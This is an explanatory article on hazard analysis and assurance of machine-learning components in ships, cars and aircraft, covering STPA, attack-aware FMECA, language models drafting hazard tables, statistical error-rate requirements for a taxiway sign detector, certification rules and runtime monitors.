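| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The planner orders no turn although a boat lies ahead |
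| Given | The planner orders a turn towards a boat that is not on its list |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner orders the turn less than 528 metres from the boat |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner ends the turn early because the boat has dropped off its list |

The analyst then asks why each of these might happen. The answers are called *causal scenarios*, and there are two broad kinds. In the first, the controller gives an unsafe command. For example, the planner orders no turn because its list wrongly shows clear water, an error caused by having too few boats without wakes in the network's training data. In the second, the command is sound but has no effect. For example, the planner might order the turn just as the operator takes control, so the autopilot ignores the order.

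In the earlier timing example, glare delays detection until 1,000 metres. That leaves 65 seconds to order the turn, but the remote operator needs 90. An FMECA would probably miss this scenario because the danger comes from a combination of two delays that the specification may allow separately.

The analyst turns each scenario into a *safety constraint*. Here it could be that the ship must stay slow enough to give the operator at least 90 seconds between detection and the last turning point. With detection at 1,000 metres, this limits the ship to about 11 knots if the rudder delay and turning circle stay the same. At that speed the last turning point is about 480 metres from the boat, and the ship reaches it just over 90 seconds after detection.

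This constraint is specific enough to test, but it requires something on board to estimate how far away the network can currently detect a small boat, and that estimate can also be wrong. Analysts are meant to repeat *STPA* for this reason. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) sets out a procedure for systems with machine learning in which analysts may add a controller to deal with a scenario, then go through the steps again with the changed control structure.

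Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning-enabled systems, including five on autonomous ships and one on drones. Nearly all modelled only the system in operation. The survey's table lists just two that also modelled its development, where the cause of a failure to detect a boat may lie. All 31 treated a learned component as a single block.

Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and also covers the layers inside the network. For the ship, the team that assembles the training images becomes a controller, and releasing the images is one of its control actions. That action is unsafe if the images include hardly any drifting boats. As feedback, the team needs a count of missed boats from sea trials, sorted by type. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies a similar approach to self-driving cars and traces unsafe commands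 back to data quality, labelling and network design.

Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an earlier analysis of an emergency braking system. They focused on the control structures, reasoning that a fuller structure could reveal more unsafe control actions. That is plausible, but a longer list of these actions does not prove that DeepSTPA finds more of the hazards that matter.

STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities. The four unsafe control actions in the table could lead to dozens of scenarios, and STPA can't distinguish those that would happen weekly from those that may never happen. Some of the surveyed papers therefore combine it with other techniques, such as fault trees. For the ship, an engineer could use STPA to find the 90-second problem and a fault tree to show which other safeguards would have to fail at the same time.

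### SISMECA: the same table for attacks

A boat can also go unreported because somebody wants it to. Illiashenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection*, adapt the FMECA table to attacks on drones, ships and satellites. They start from an existing technique called IMECA (intrusion modes, effects and criticality analysis), in which each row lists a threat, a vulnerability, an attack and its effects. The row's criticality is a product:

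criticality = probability × severity × recovery

A low value for recovery means that operators can restore the system quickly and cheaply. Simpler versions of the table leave this factor out.

The SISMECA technique splits the effects column in two, one for security and one for safety, so analysts can set aside an attack that exposes customer data but does not endanger the ship. Suppose there is a boat ahead, and an attacker replaces the live camera pictures with old ones of empty water. The security effect is that the pictures are false, and the safety effect is that the ship holds its course towards the boat. The network correctly reports that the pictures contain no boat, so an FMECA of the network might not include this case.

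The maritime case study concerns the screens and controls in a shore control centre. An attacker poses as a legitimate user and gains access to the system, which is the effect on security, and can then send malicious commands to the ship, which is the effect on safety. Illiashenko and colleagues rate this attack as medium in probability and high in severity, which makes it a high risk. They then consider what the developer could do:

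| Measures | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | High |
| Security only | Low | High | Medium |
| Safety only | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Both | Low | Medium | Low |

The pattern makes sense because better security makes a successful attack less likely, while safety measures, such as limits on the commands the ship will accept, reduce the damage from one that succeeds. But the grades are judgements about an example, not measurements, and they are not fully consistent. The detailed table lists medium probability and high severity for security measures alone, which would mean no improvement. The rating for recovery from this attack also changes from medium in one table to low in another. By the formula, easier recovery should lower the criticality, but the criticality rises from medium to high.

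Illiashenko and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may weigh the same risk differently and that a focus on known attacks can miss new ones. Multiplying grades such as "low" and "high" has the same weakness as multiplying FMECA scores, because the distances between grades or scores are undefined.

A bigger limitation for tracing AI failures is that the case studies treat the AI, which detects intruders, as a black box. According to the paper, failures or other anomalies of such AI can put a vehicle into a dangerous state, but every row in its worked tables starts with hackers. The tables therefore don't cover a network that accidentally fails to detect a boat. That failure would have to come from an ordinary FMECA, and the paper proposes merging the two sets of results.

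### Can language models draft the analysis?

All these methods take a lot of work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that a company new to STPA start with one or two people and a narrow problem, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety can learn the method within a few weeks. Many researchers now use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to draft the tables. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) is one of several proposals to build these models into STPA.

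Language models do best when the answers are already in a document. In *From Documents to Database* (2025), a fairly small model listed the places where 12 types of industrial equipment can fail. When it was given the whole reference document, it found 84% of the entries in the experts' lists, and 99% of the entries it produced were correct by those lists. The missing 16% matter more than the wrong 1% because a reviewer can cross out a wrong entry but may not notice a missing one. The test covered only where equipment fails, not the causes or effects.

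A language model can sometimes identify failure modes that human analysts miss. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) mentions a study in which ChatGPT did so. Judging whether it could replace the analysts would also require knowing which failure modes they found and ChatGPT missed.

When language models generate whole accident scenarios, the results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, used incident reports that pilots, controllers and others had sent to NASA. They asked three small models to invent a scenario with a given outcome, such as a diverted flight, and to describe it both as a list of factors and as a story. An output was invalid if it broke the required format, used values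 that were not allowed or had the wrong outcome. The share of invalid outputs ranged from 4% with the best set-up to 98% with the worst, and extra training on past reports usually increased it.

Mascia and colleagues then measured how closely each valid scenario resembled a real report that the models had not been given. The set-up they judged best overall produced scenarios about as realistic as those from specialised search programs, although 13% of its outputs were invalid. When one of those programs supplied the factors and the language model wrote only the story, none of the lists of factors were invalid. But similarity to past reports is an awkward measure for hazard analysis, because an important new hazard may resemble none of them. The researchers leave analysts to review every scenario and judge its severity.

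*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that a language model can skip part of the work. In the paper's STPA tool, the model proposes the control structure, and ordinary code then creates four blank entries for every command, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from overlooking the hazard of a late turn, but only if it has listed the turn as a command.

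They tried five models on an emergency braking system, a medical pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with one model to 183 with another. These counts don't show how many entries were useful, or which hazards the shorter analyses left out. But two engineers using different models could end up with very different analyses.

The tool also gives the model written rules, such as not to invent safety standards. On 20 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, these rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. In an early run, stronger rules also seemed to make the model cover more of the tool's own hazards, but the effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test under controlled settings.

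The largest of these tests concerns cars and shows a clear weakness in rating risks. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected from industrial projects 3,000 cases in which a car accelerates or drives off unintentionally. Safety engineers had rated each case for the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how easily people could still avoid the harm. A fixed table turns these three ratings into a risk class, from "no special safety requirement" up to class D.

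Nine language models were good at naming who was at risk but poor at choosing the risk class. Their best score was 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every class counts equally, however rare it is. Simple hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the rate of one dangerous error, assigning no safety class to a case that needed one, from 14.9% to 41.0%.

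Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible accounts of a hazard, but the best score they report for the chain of events leading to the hazard was only 0.2 out of 1. The test itself may partly explain the low score. In one published example, the engineers' answer includes a downhill road that does not appear in the scenario as printed. The study also covers only one type of malfunction, and stronger models have since come out.

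The models had particular trouble judging whether people could still avoid the harm. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated this easy to control and chose class B, while the model rated it hard to control and chose class D. In the ship's case, an analyst has to make the same kind of judgement about whether a remote operator could still prevent the collision after the network has failed to detect the boat. A language model could save time by filling in the guide-word table, but an engineer should calculate the 65- and 90-second figures.

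## How low must a neural network's error rate be, and can it be shown?

A fault tree gives the probability of a hazardous state only if every event at the bottom has a probability. For a neural network, engineers can work backwards from the risk allowed for the aircraft to the acceptable share of images the network gets wrong. Pai did this for the emergency braking system described earlier, in which a network searches camera images for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. EASA's 2024 guidance proposed linking the aircraft's risk to the network's error rate but, as Pai points out, did not explain how.

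### From the whole aircraft to a single image

The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the cockpit alert, which can sound for no reason or stay silent when the aircraft nears a restricted area. Possible causes include random hardware failures, a faulty warning display and a braking controller that receives wrong information about signs. That information comes from the network and the logic that evaluates its detections, so "the system fails to confirm a sign" is one of the events at the bottom of the tree. Pai follows the aviation practice of leaving mistakes in conventional software out of such trees, but includes the network's mistakes.

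A malfunction of the alert is a minor failure condition, with a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, which allows a risk of 4 × 10⁻³ over an average four-hour flight. Pai allocates a tenth of that to missed signs, following a 2024 study of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues. An aircraft passes two of these signs per flight on average, so the limit per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 2 missed signs in 10,000. Pai calls this the limit per taxi operation, counting each approach to a sign as one operation.

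The system has to find the sign at taxiing speeds of up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), starting from a distance of 85 metres. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres if the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The design provides 12 images in that time, or about ten per second.

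The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If every image has the same probability *p* of a miss, and the images are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing the sign:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images the network misses. Exactly 7 misses can occur in 792 ways. For *p* = 0.1, each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, and together they come to 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the terms for 8 to 12 misses brings the total to about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the 2 in 10,000 that the objective allows. The probability reaches that limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests, which leaves some margin.

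So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could be good enough, provided the assumptions hold. The limit depends strongly on how many detections the system requires. The formula gives a maximum miss rate of only about 0.083 for 7 detections out of 12, and about 0.172 for 5 out of 12. Pai's graphical solution gives slightly higher limits of 0.087 and 0.177. However, with a lower threshold, a few false detections are enough to trigger a false alert. Pai analyses only approaches with a sign, and acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

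Dmitriev and colleagues had arrived at a looser limit of 0.19, with a threshold of 5 detections. They used a Poisson approximation, which Pai considers poorly justified here, and acknowledged that the binomial formula is more precise. With the same values, that formula gives a probability of about 4 in 10,000, twice the maximum allowed.

One of Pai's additional requirements is harder to defend. It caps the share of misses in each set of 12 images at 0.187, which permits two misses but not three. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would break this rule in about 11% of sets, yet it would still confirm the sign easily.

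### How many test images are enough?

Developers can only estimate a network's true miss rate from a sample. To find out how large the sample must be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here *n* is the number of test images, ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger gap. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. With δ at 1 in 1,000, the formula requires 26,393 independent images. If the network misses 10% of them, developers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is no higher than 11.2%.

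Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images. The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so its estimate is conservative. Pai mentions a normal approximation as an alternative, which would require about 6,800 images if its assumptions hold.

The images also have to be independent and representative of the places where the aircraft will taxi. Twelve images from one approach show nearly the same scene, so 26,393 images from 2,200 approaches provide much less evidence than 26,393 independent images would. To satisfy the formula strictly, developers would need a separate approach for nearly every image.

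### When all twelve images fail together

The binomial formula is also unreliable here because the images are near-duplicates. In 1.2 seconds the sun barely moves, and a drop of water on the lens or dirt on the sign stays where it is. If one of these makes the network get the first image wrong, it will probably get most of the others wrong too.

In the extreme case, the network gets either all 12 images right or all 12 wrong. It then misses the sign with a probability of 0.1, which is some 2,000 times the formula's result and 500 times the limit. Real networks fall somewhere in between. The table compares four invented cases, in each of which the network misses 10% of images under ordinary conditions:

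| How the errors occur | Average miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.100 | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| On 1% of approaches, the miss rate rises to one half | 0.104 | 0.004 | 20 times |
| On 1% of approaches, the network misses every image | 0.109 | 0.010 | 50 times |
| Every approach is all right or all wrong | 0.100 | 0.1 | 500 times |

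The average miss rate hardly changes from row to row, but the probability of missing the sign changes by a factor of 2,000. A network that normally misses 9% of images, but misses every image on 1% of approaches, has an average miss rate of 9.9%. It would pass a test that allows an average of 10%, yet it would miss signs 50 times too often.

The formula also limits how often such conditions can occur. If the other images have a miss rate of 0.1, independent errors already account for 0.5 of the 2 missed signs allowed in 10,000 operations. That leaves about 1.5 in 10,000 for everything that can blind the network for a whole approach, including low sun, rain on the lens and a sign half hidden by snow. At most airports, at least one of these is surely more common than that, though it may not blind the network completely. A lasting condition can nevertheless have a large effect, as it did on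 TaxiNet, which misjudged the aircraft's heading far more often in the dark.

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but replies that the formula is for setting requirements, not for verifying that a finished system meets them. To verify that, developers have to test the system with realistic, correlated images.

This is a good answer for the top-level requirement, that the system miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. A test with complete approaches would expose a network that can fail when the lens is wet. But the answer doesn't justify the per-image limit of 0.1. Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, but this is true only if the images are independent, as the construction assumes. Otherwise, a network can satisfy the per-image limit, with 6 detections required for confirmation, and still violate the objective by a wide margin. The limit is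 useful as a training target, but a developer who has reached it still has to test the whole system.

Such a test is feasible for the sign detector. If the system confirms the sign on about 15,000 independent approaches in a row, its developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. At two signs per flight, an airline would collect that many approaches in 7,500 flights.

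The National Academies recommend a way to find the bad conditions earlier. Developers would divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and have a separate team gather the test data. Wet lenses at dusk would then have their own miss rate instead of being averaged with other conditions. This takes far more data. For example, 100 scenarios with 26,393 images each would require about 2.6 million images. The method also can't cover conditions missing from the catalogue.

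### Can a network that never changes its answer have a failure probability?

Some engineers object to Pai's first step, assigning a failure probability to a trained network, because the network always gives the same answer to the same image. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies drafting aviation's standard for machine learning, treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". In this view, only the hardware around the model, such as sensors and processors, fails at random.

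For Pai, the randomness comes from which images the network receives. Pai proves that the resulting failure probability equals what machine-learning researchers call the *generalisation error*, if each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. The generalisation error is then the share of wrong answers a model would give on new inputs. Pai concedes that aviation's recommended practice for fault trees provides only for hardware failures, but argues that the mathematics works just as well with any other probability.

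The "correct or incorrect" view is harder to maintain for a neural network than for hand-written code. No one expects a vision network to be right about every image, and the same presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A network that is allowed to miss 10% of images can be correct only in the sense that it meets a requirement that includes an error rate. Both sides therefore need the error rate, but they disagree about whether it is a pass mark for the software or a value that engineers may combine with hardware failure rates in a fault tree.

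The second use is dangerous because an engineer who finds 2 × 10⁻⁴ in a fault tree may treat it like the failure rate of a bearing, install two copies of the network and square the figure to get 4 × 10⁻⁸. The second copy adds no protection because it makes the same mistakes. The figure also holds only for a particular mix of images. The probability is still meaningful, but a fault tree that includes it should state the conditions it applies to and which other events share its causes.

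### Three billion hours without a failure

The sign detector is an easy case because pilots back it up. If it had no backup and a missed sign could cause a catastrophe, the objective would be a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and testing could not show that a system meets it.

Suppose a system's failures occur independently at a constant rate. If that rate is λ per hour, the probability of *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5%, which takes t = ln(20) / λ, or about 3 / λ hours.

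| Objective per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | less than a day |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | five weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last figure to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers then retrained the network, they would, strictly speaking, have to restart the test, because the retrained network would be a different one.

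The argument applies to all software, and Butler and Finelli made it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a popular way around it, running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. This works only if the programs fail independently, and showing independence at such low rates would also take an impossible amount of testing. Independence is doubtful for neural networks, because two networks trained on similar images are likely to make errors on the same images.

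Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an engineer knows nothing about a program beforehand and considers every failure rate equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the program will survive another *s* hours is t / (t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the engineer can therefore claim only a 50% chance that the program will survive the next thousand, and claiming the same chance for a billion hours would require a billion hours without a failure. To claim more, the engineer needs other evidence, such as how the developers designed and checked the program.

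For conventional software, aviation relies on that kind of evidence, including checks that the tests have exercised every part of the code. Such checks reveal little about a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer draw on experience at two helicopter makers and an avionics company to point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage and prove nothing. Mathematical proofs could fill part of the gap, but the National Academies found in 2025 that they did not scale to large vision networks and that verification was "forced to rely on testing". Developers of learned components therefore depend more on testing than other software developers do, even though testing is least useful at rates as low as 10⁻⁹.

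Simulation can shorten the testing. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight at ten times real speed, would complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. But the result would apply only to the simulated world. If a situation that fools the network occurs once in 100 million real flight hours and the simulator never produces it, the network would pass the test even though its real failure rate was at least ten times too high. The simulator would have to be shown to be accurate down to events that rare, which raises the original problem again.

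The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. They want components redesigned to keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions a system is approved for. That would help with the correlated errors in the sign detector, but a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ would still not be measurable. For the most severe failure conditions, the safety argument therefore has to rest partly on something other than the network, such as a runtime monitor or a conventional backup.

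### What the regulators require

Aviation authorities currently avoid the problem by keeping machine learning out of the functions where it would arise. Development assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only at levels C and D, and only if they learned from labelled examples before entering service. Developers also can't claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. These limits would allow the sign detector but exclude the camera-based runway alignment system studied for the FAA by Paul and colleagues, who rate the loss of that system as catastrophic.

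**EASA** has the most detailed expectations. Its guidance asks developers for:

- performance measured on independent data that reflect real operating conditions
- quantified *generalisation bounds*, which limit how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training data
- evidence that small disturbances of the input do not upset the output
- proof that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one that the developers trained, since the two run on different computers.

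Pai's 26,393 images are an example of the second item. EASA doesn't prescribe a bound, so each developer has to derive one and persuade the agency that it is adequate.

None of this was binding law by the autumn of 2026. EASA's first formal proposal, from November 2025, responds to the European Union's AI Act and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) went further in its June draft guidance, which was open for comments until 12 August, and considered reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. In the meantime, EASA can approve individual systems under special conditions based on its guidance.

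**The FAA** states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". It has so far issued no general rules to replace that approach, and instead agrees with each applicant on what evidence will be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the first notable case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests fuel-efficient or otherwise optimal cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins chose the function because a bad suggestion does little harm, which put it at level D. The company documented the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved this as a way to show compliance. The case shows that a learned component can get through the existing process, but because it was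 at level D, it gives little indication of how the FAA would judge a network that an aircraft depends on.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. The report covers research from 2021 to 2024 and is in the US transport department's library.

**The joint standard**, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is supposed to give both authorities a common basis. Like EASA's guidance, the August 2025 draft stops at level C and excludes systems that keep learning in service. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control, but not information security or human factors. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committees had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but that month's annual report from EUROCAE (2026) still lists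 it as under development, and the target has moved to December 2026. EUROCAE plans a companion document on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

Even a published standard may not satisfy the FAA. EASA worries mainly about whether the standard will be ready in time for the European rules, but the FAA objects to the draft's content. The draft concentrates on how developers build a network, while the FAA wants evidence about the finished product. The FAA has proposed six characteristics for developers to specify and demonstrate: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data.

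The FAA's emphasis on the finished product suits neural networks, because even careful training can produce a network with a blind spot. But none of the six characteristics, as Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, directly concerns whether errors are isolated or consecutive. A developer could measure the sign detector's expected error on 26,393 shuffled images and report it with high confidence without discovering that rain on the lens makes the network miss all 12 images of a sign.

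## Do monitors and protective AI remove the danger or add to it?

Testing cannot show that a neural network fails less than once in a billion flight hours. Designers therefore often pair the network with a simpler function that can take over before a wrong output does harm, an arrangement called *runtime assurance*. It works only if the simpler function detects the problem in time and triggers a safe action.

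### Propose, check, take over

Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. An AI component proposes an action, such as a steering angle. A *runtime monitor* compares the vehicle's present or predicted state with a safety boundary, such as the edge of the taxiway. If the vehicle gets too close to the boundary, a switch transfers control to a backup that engineers have verified by conventional means.

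The AI component can then be as complicated as its developers like, because the safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which have to keep working when the AI fails. In the NASA drone flight tests that Ancel (2024) describes, the safety software ran independently of the autopilot, assessed risk during flight and could start an emergency action automatically or through the pilot.

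*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four things a monitor can check: the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the vehicle. An input monitor might reject a very dark image, and an output monitor might reject a position that jumps ten metres between two images. A vehicle-state monitor checks only the vehicle, for example how close a wheel is to the edge, without examining the network.

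Cofer also asks whether the monitor and backup can be easier to verify than the network. For an altitude limit they can, because an altimeter and a little code are enough. This is much harder for a ship's lookout, because a monitor that could reliably tell when the network had missed a boat would itself have to find the boat, using a sensor that registers it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor can detect a violation only if the relevant state is available to it.

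### How early the backup has to take over

While the monitor detects the problem and the switch operates, the vehicle keeps moving towards the boundary. It moves closer still while the backup brings it under control. The monitor therefore has to act while the remaining margin is at least as large as the distance lost to these delays plus the recovery distance:

M ≥ v · (t_d + t_s) + r

M is the remaining margin, v is the speed towards the boundary, t_d is the detection delay, t_s is the switching time, and r is the recovery distance, also measured towards the boundary.

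The outer wheel of the taxiing aircraft described earlier has 3 metres of pavement to spare. Suppose detection takes 1 second, switching to the backup takes half a second, and the backup then brakes in a straight line at 3 metres per second squared.

| Taxi speed | Nose points off the centreline by | Lost to delays | Lost while braking | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2° | 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 1.1 m |
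| 10 m/s | 10° | 2.6 m | 2.9 m | 5.5 m |
| 5 m/s | 10° | 1.3 m | 0.7 m | 2.0 m |

In the middle row, all the aircraft's wheels are still on the pavement, but this backup can no longer keep them there. A monitor that checks only the distance to the edge would raise the alarm too late. The monitor also has to account for speed and heading, and add a margin for its own measurement error.

A jet's recovery is too complicated for a table like this. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead have the software continually predict what would happen if the backup, a level 180-degree turn, took over at that moment. The software treats the jet's state as safe only if the backup would keep the jet within every limit and bring it to a condition it can hold.

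Their system, Guardrails, also avoids an abrupt switch by mixing the two sets of commands. The backup's share is e^(−βh), where h is the smallest predicted margin and β is a constant that engineers tune. The share is close to zero far from any limit and rises to 100% at the limit.

### Tests on aircraft

In September 2024, Guardrails flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base. Guardrails supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues report that it passed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, it kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits.

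The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's model assumed. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between pilot and backup. Guardrails also intervened rather early above the altitude floor. Fourteen passes are too few to establish a failure rate. If the tests were independent, a system with a 19% chance of failing each one would still have a 5% chance of passing all 14. The flights did not test how Guardrails would handle an AI pilot, whose mistakes might be quite different.

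In Cofer's demonstration, a neural network estimated an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway from camera images. The Collins Aerospace team deliberately trained it badly, using only morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe, and did so again at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration in which the team used a test aircraft and an intruder. A neural planner and a conventional one each proposed a route around the intruder, and a selector predicted where both routes would lead before choosing one. The scenarios included an intentionally defective network. A separate mathematical check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network showed why a selector is useful. The network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying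 in the same direction, but not always from one coming towards it.

In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal trained a second neural network to monitor TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. They used a flight simulator to calculate the positions from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds, and labelled the camera images from those positions as dangerous. The training set had 240,000 images from three airports. In tests at a new time of day and at two new airports, the monitor flagged between 90% and 97% of the dangerous images. An alarm makes the aircraft slow down or stop.

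At the worst airport, the monitor missed nearly one in ten dangerous images. A later image may still trigger the alarm, unless the same shadow misleads both networks for several seconds. The monitor is also a learned component, so its developers have to justify trusting it in conditions it has never encountered.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compares two backups for TaxiNet. One takes the aircraft's position from GPS, and the other reduces speed. Both shrink the set of starting positions from which the aircraft leaves the runway. The extra computing lowers the control rate from 33 to 25 cycles per second, so an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second travels about 5 centimetres farther in each cycle.

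### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Many monitors check whether an input resembles the training data, on the assumption that a network is reliable on familiar images and unreliable on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this confuses familiarity with correctness, since a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

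Their example of the first case is a network that sorts small photographs of animals and vehicles. It classifies 94% of the original test images correctly and 80% after the researchers brighten them moderately. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

The second case is more dangerous. Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar images, meaning those from outside the original collection. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when the sets showed kinds of objects that the network had never learned, which should suit such a detector best, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered by an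 attacker.

These were ordinary image collections, so the 7% does not apply to a drone or ship, although the argument does. A developer who reports that a monitor recognises 99% of unfamiliar images has not shown how many wrong outputs it stops. Guérin and colleagues recommend measuring that directly, which is easy on test images with known answers.

A monitor can also use the network's own confidence, but *GURU* notes that such estimates get worse under dataset shift, when an independent check matters most. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the network's output against the runway's geometry. The network marks the four corners of a runway in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each. The software then searches for an aircraft position and orientation from which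 the real runway's corners would appear where the network marked them.

The four runway corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra coordinates allow a check, because badly placed corners usually fit no possible view of the runway. Valentin and colleagues shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's outputs, an error like one the network had made. The check clearly separated these cases from normal ones.

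The check still depends on the network estimating its uncertainty accurately. If the network understates its uncertainty, the check raises too many alarms, and if it overstates it, the check misses real errors. The check also fails if all the corners are wrong in a consistent way. For example, if the network marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they would fit together perfectly and the aircraft would be lined up with the wrong runway.

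### Why a second network may not help

A consistent error of this kind is a common-cause failure within a single network. Installing two networks and comparing their outputs can fail for the same reason. Identical copies, as in triplicated computing on a satellite, share every learned mistake, so comparing them does not reveal those mistakes.

Networks with different designs are better, but their failures are seldom independent. Suppose each network misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss one obstacle in a million. If a twentieth of each network's misses come from causes that make both miss, such as a wet lens, both miss about one obstacle in 20,000, or fifty times as many.

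Gupta and colleagues also tested a related method, an *ensemble*, which treats differences between the outputs of several networks as a warning. The ensemble was worse than their trained monitor at predicting which images would lead the aircraft off the runway. Networks trained for the same task can all give the same wrong answer, and their outputs can also differ because of errors that the steering would soon correct.

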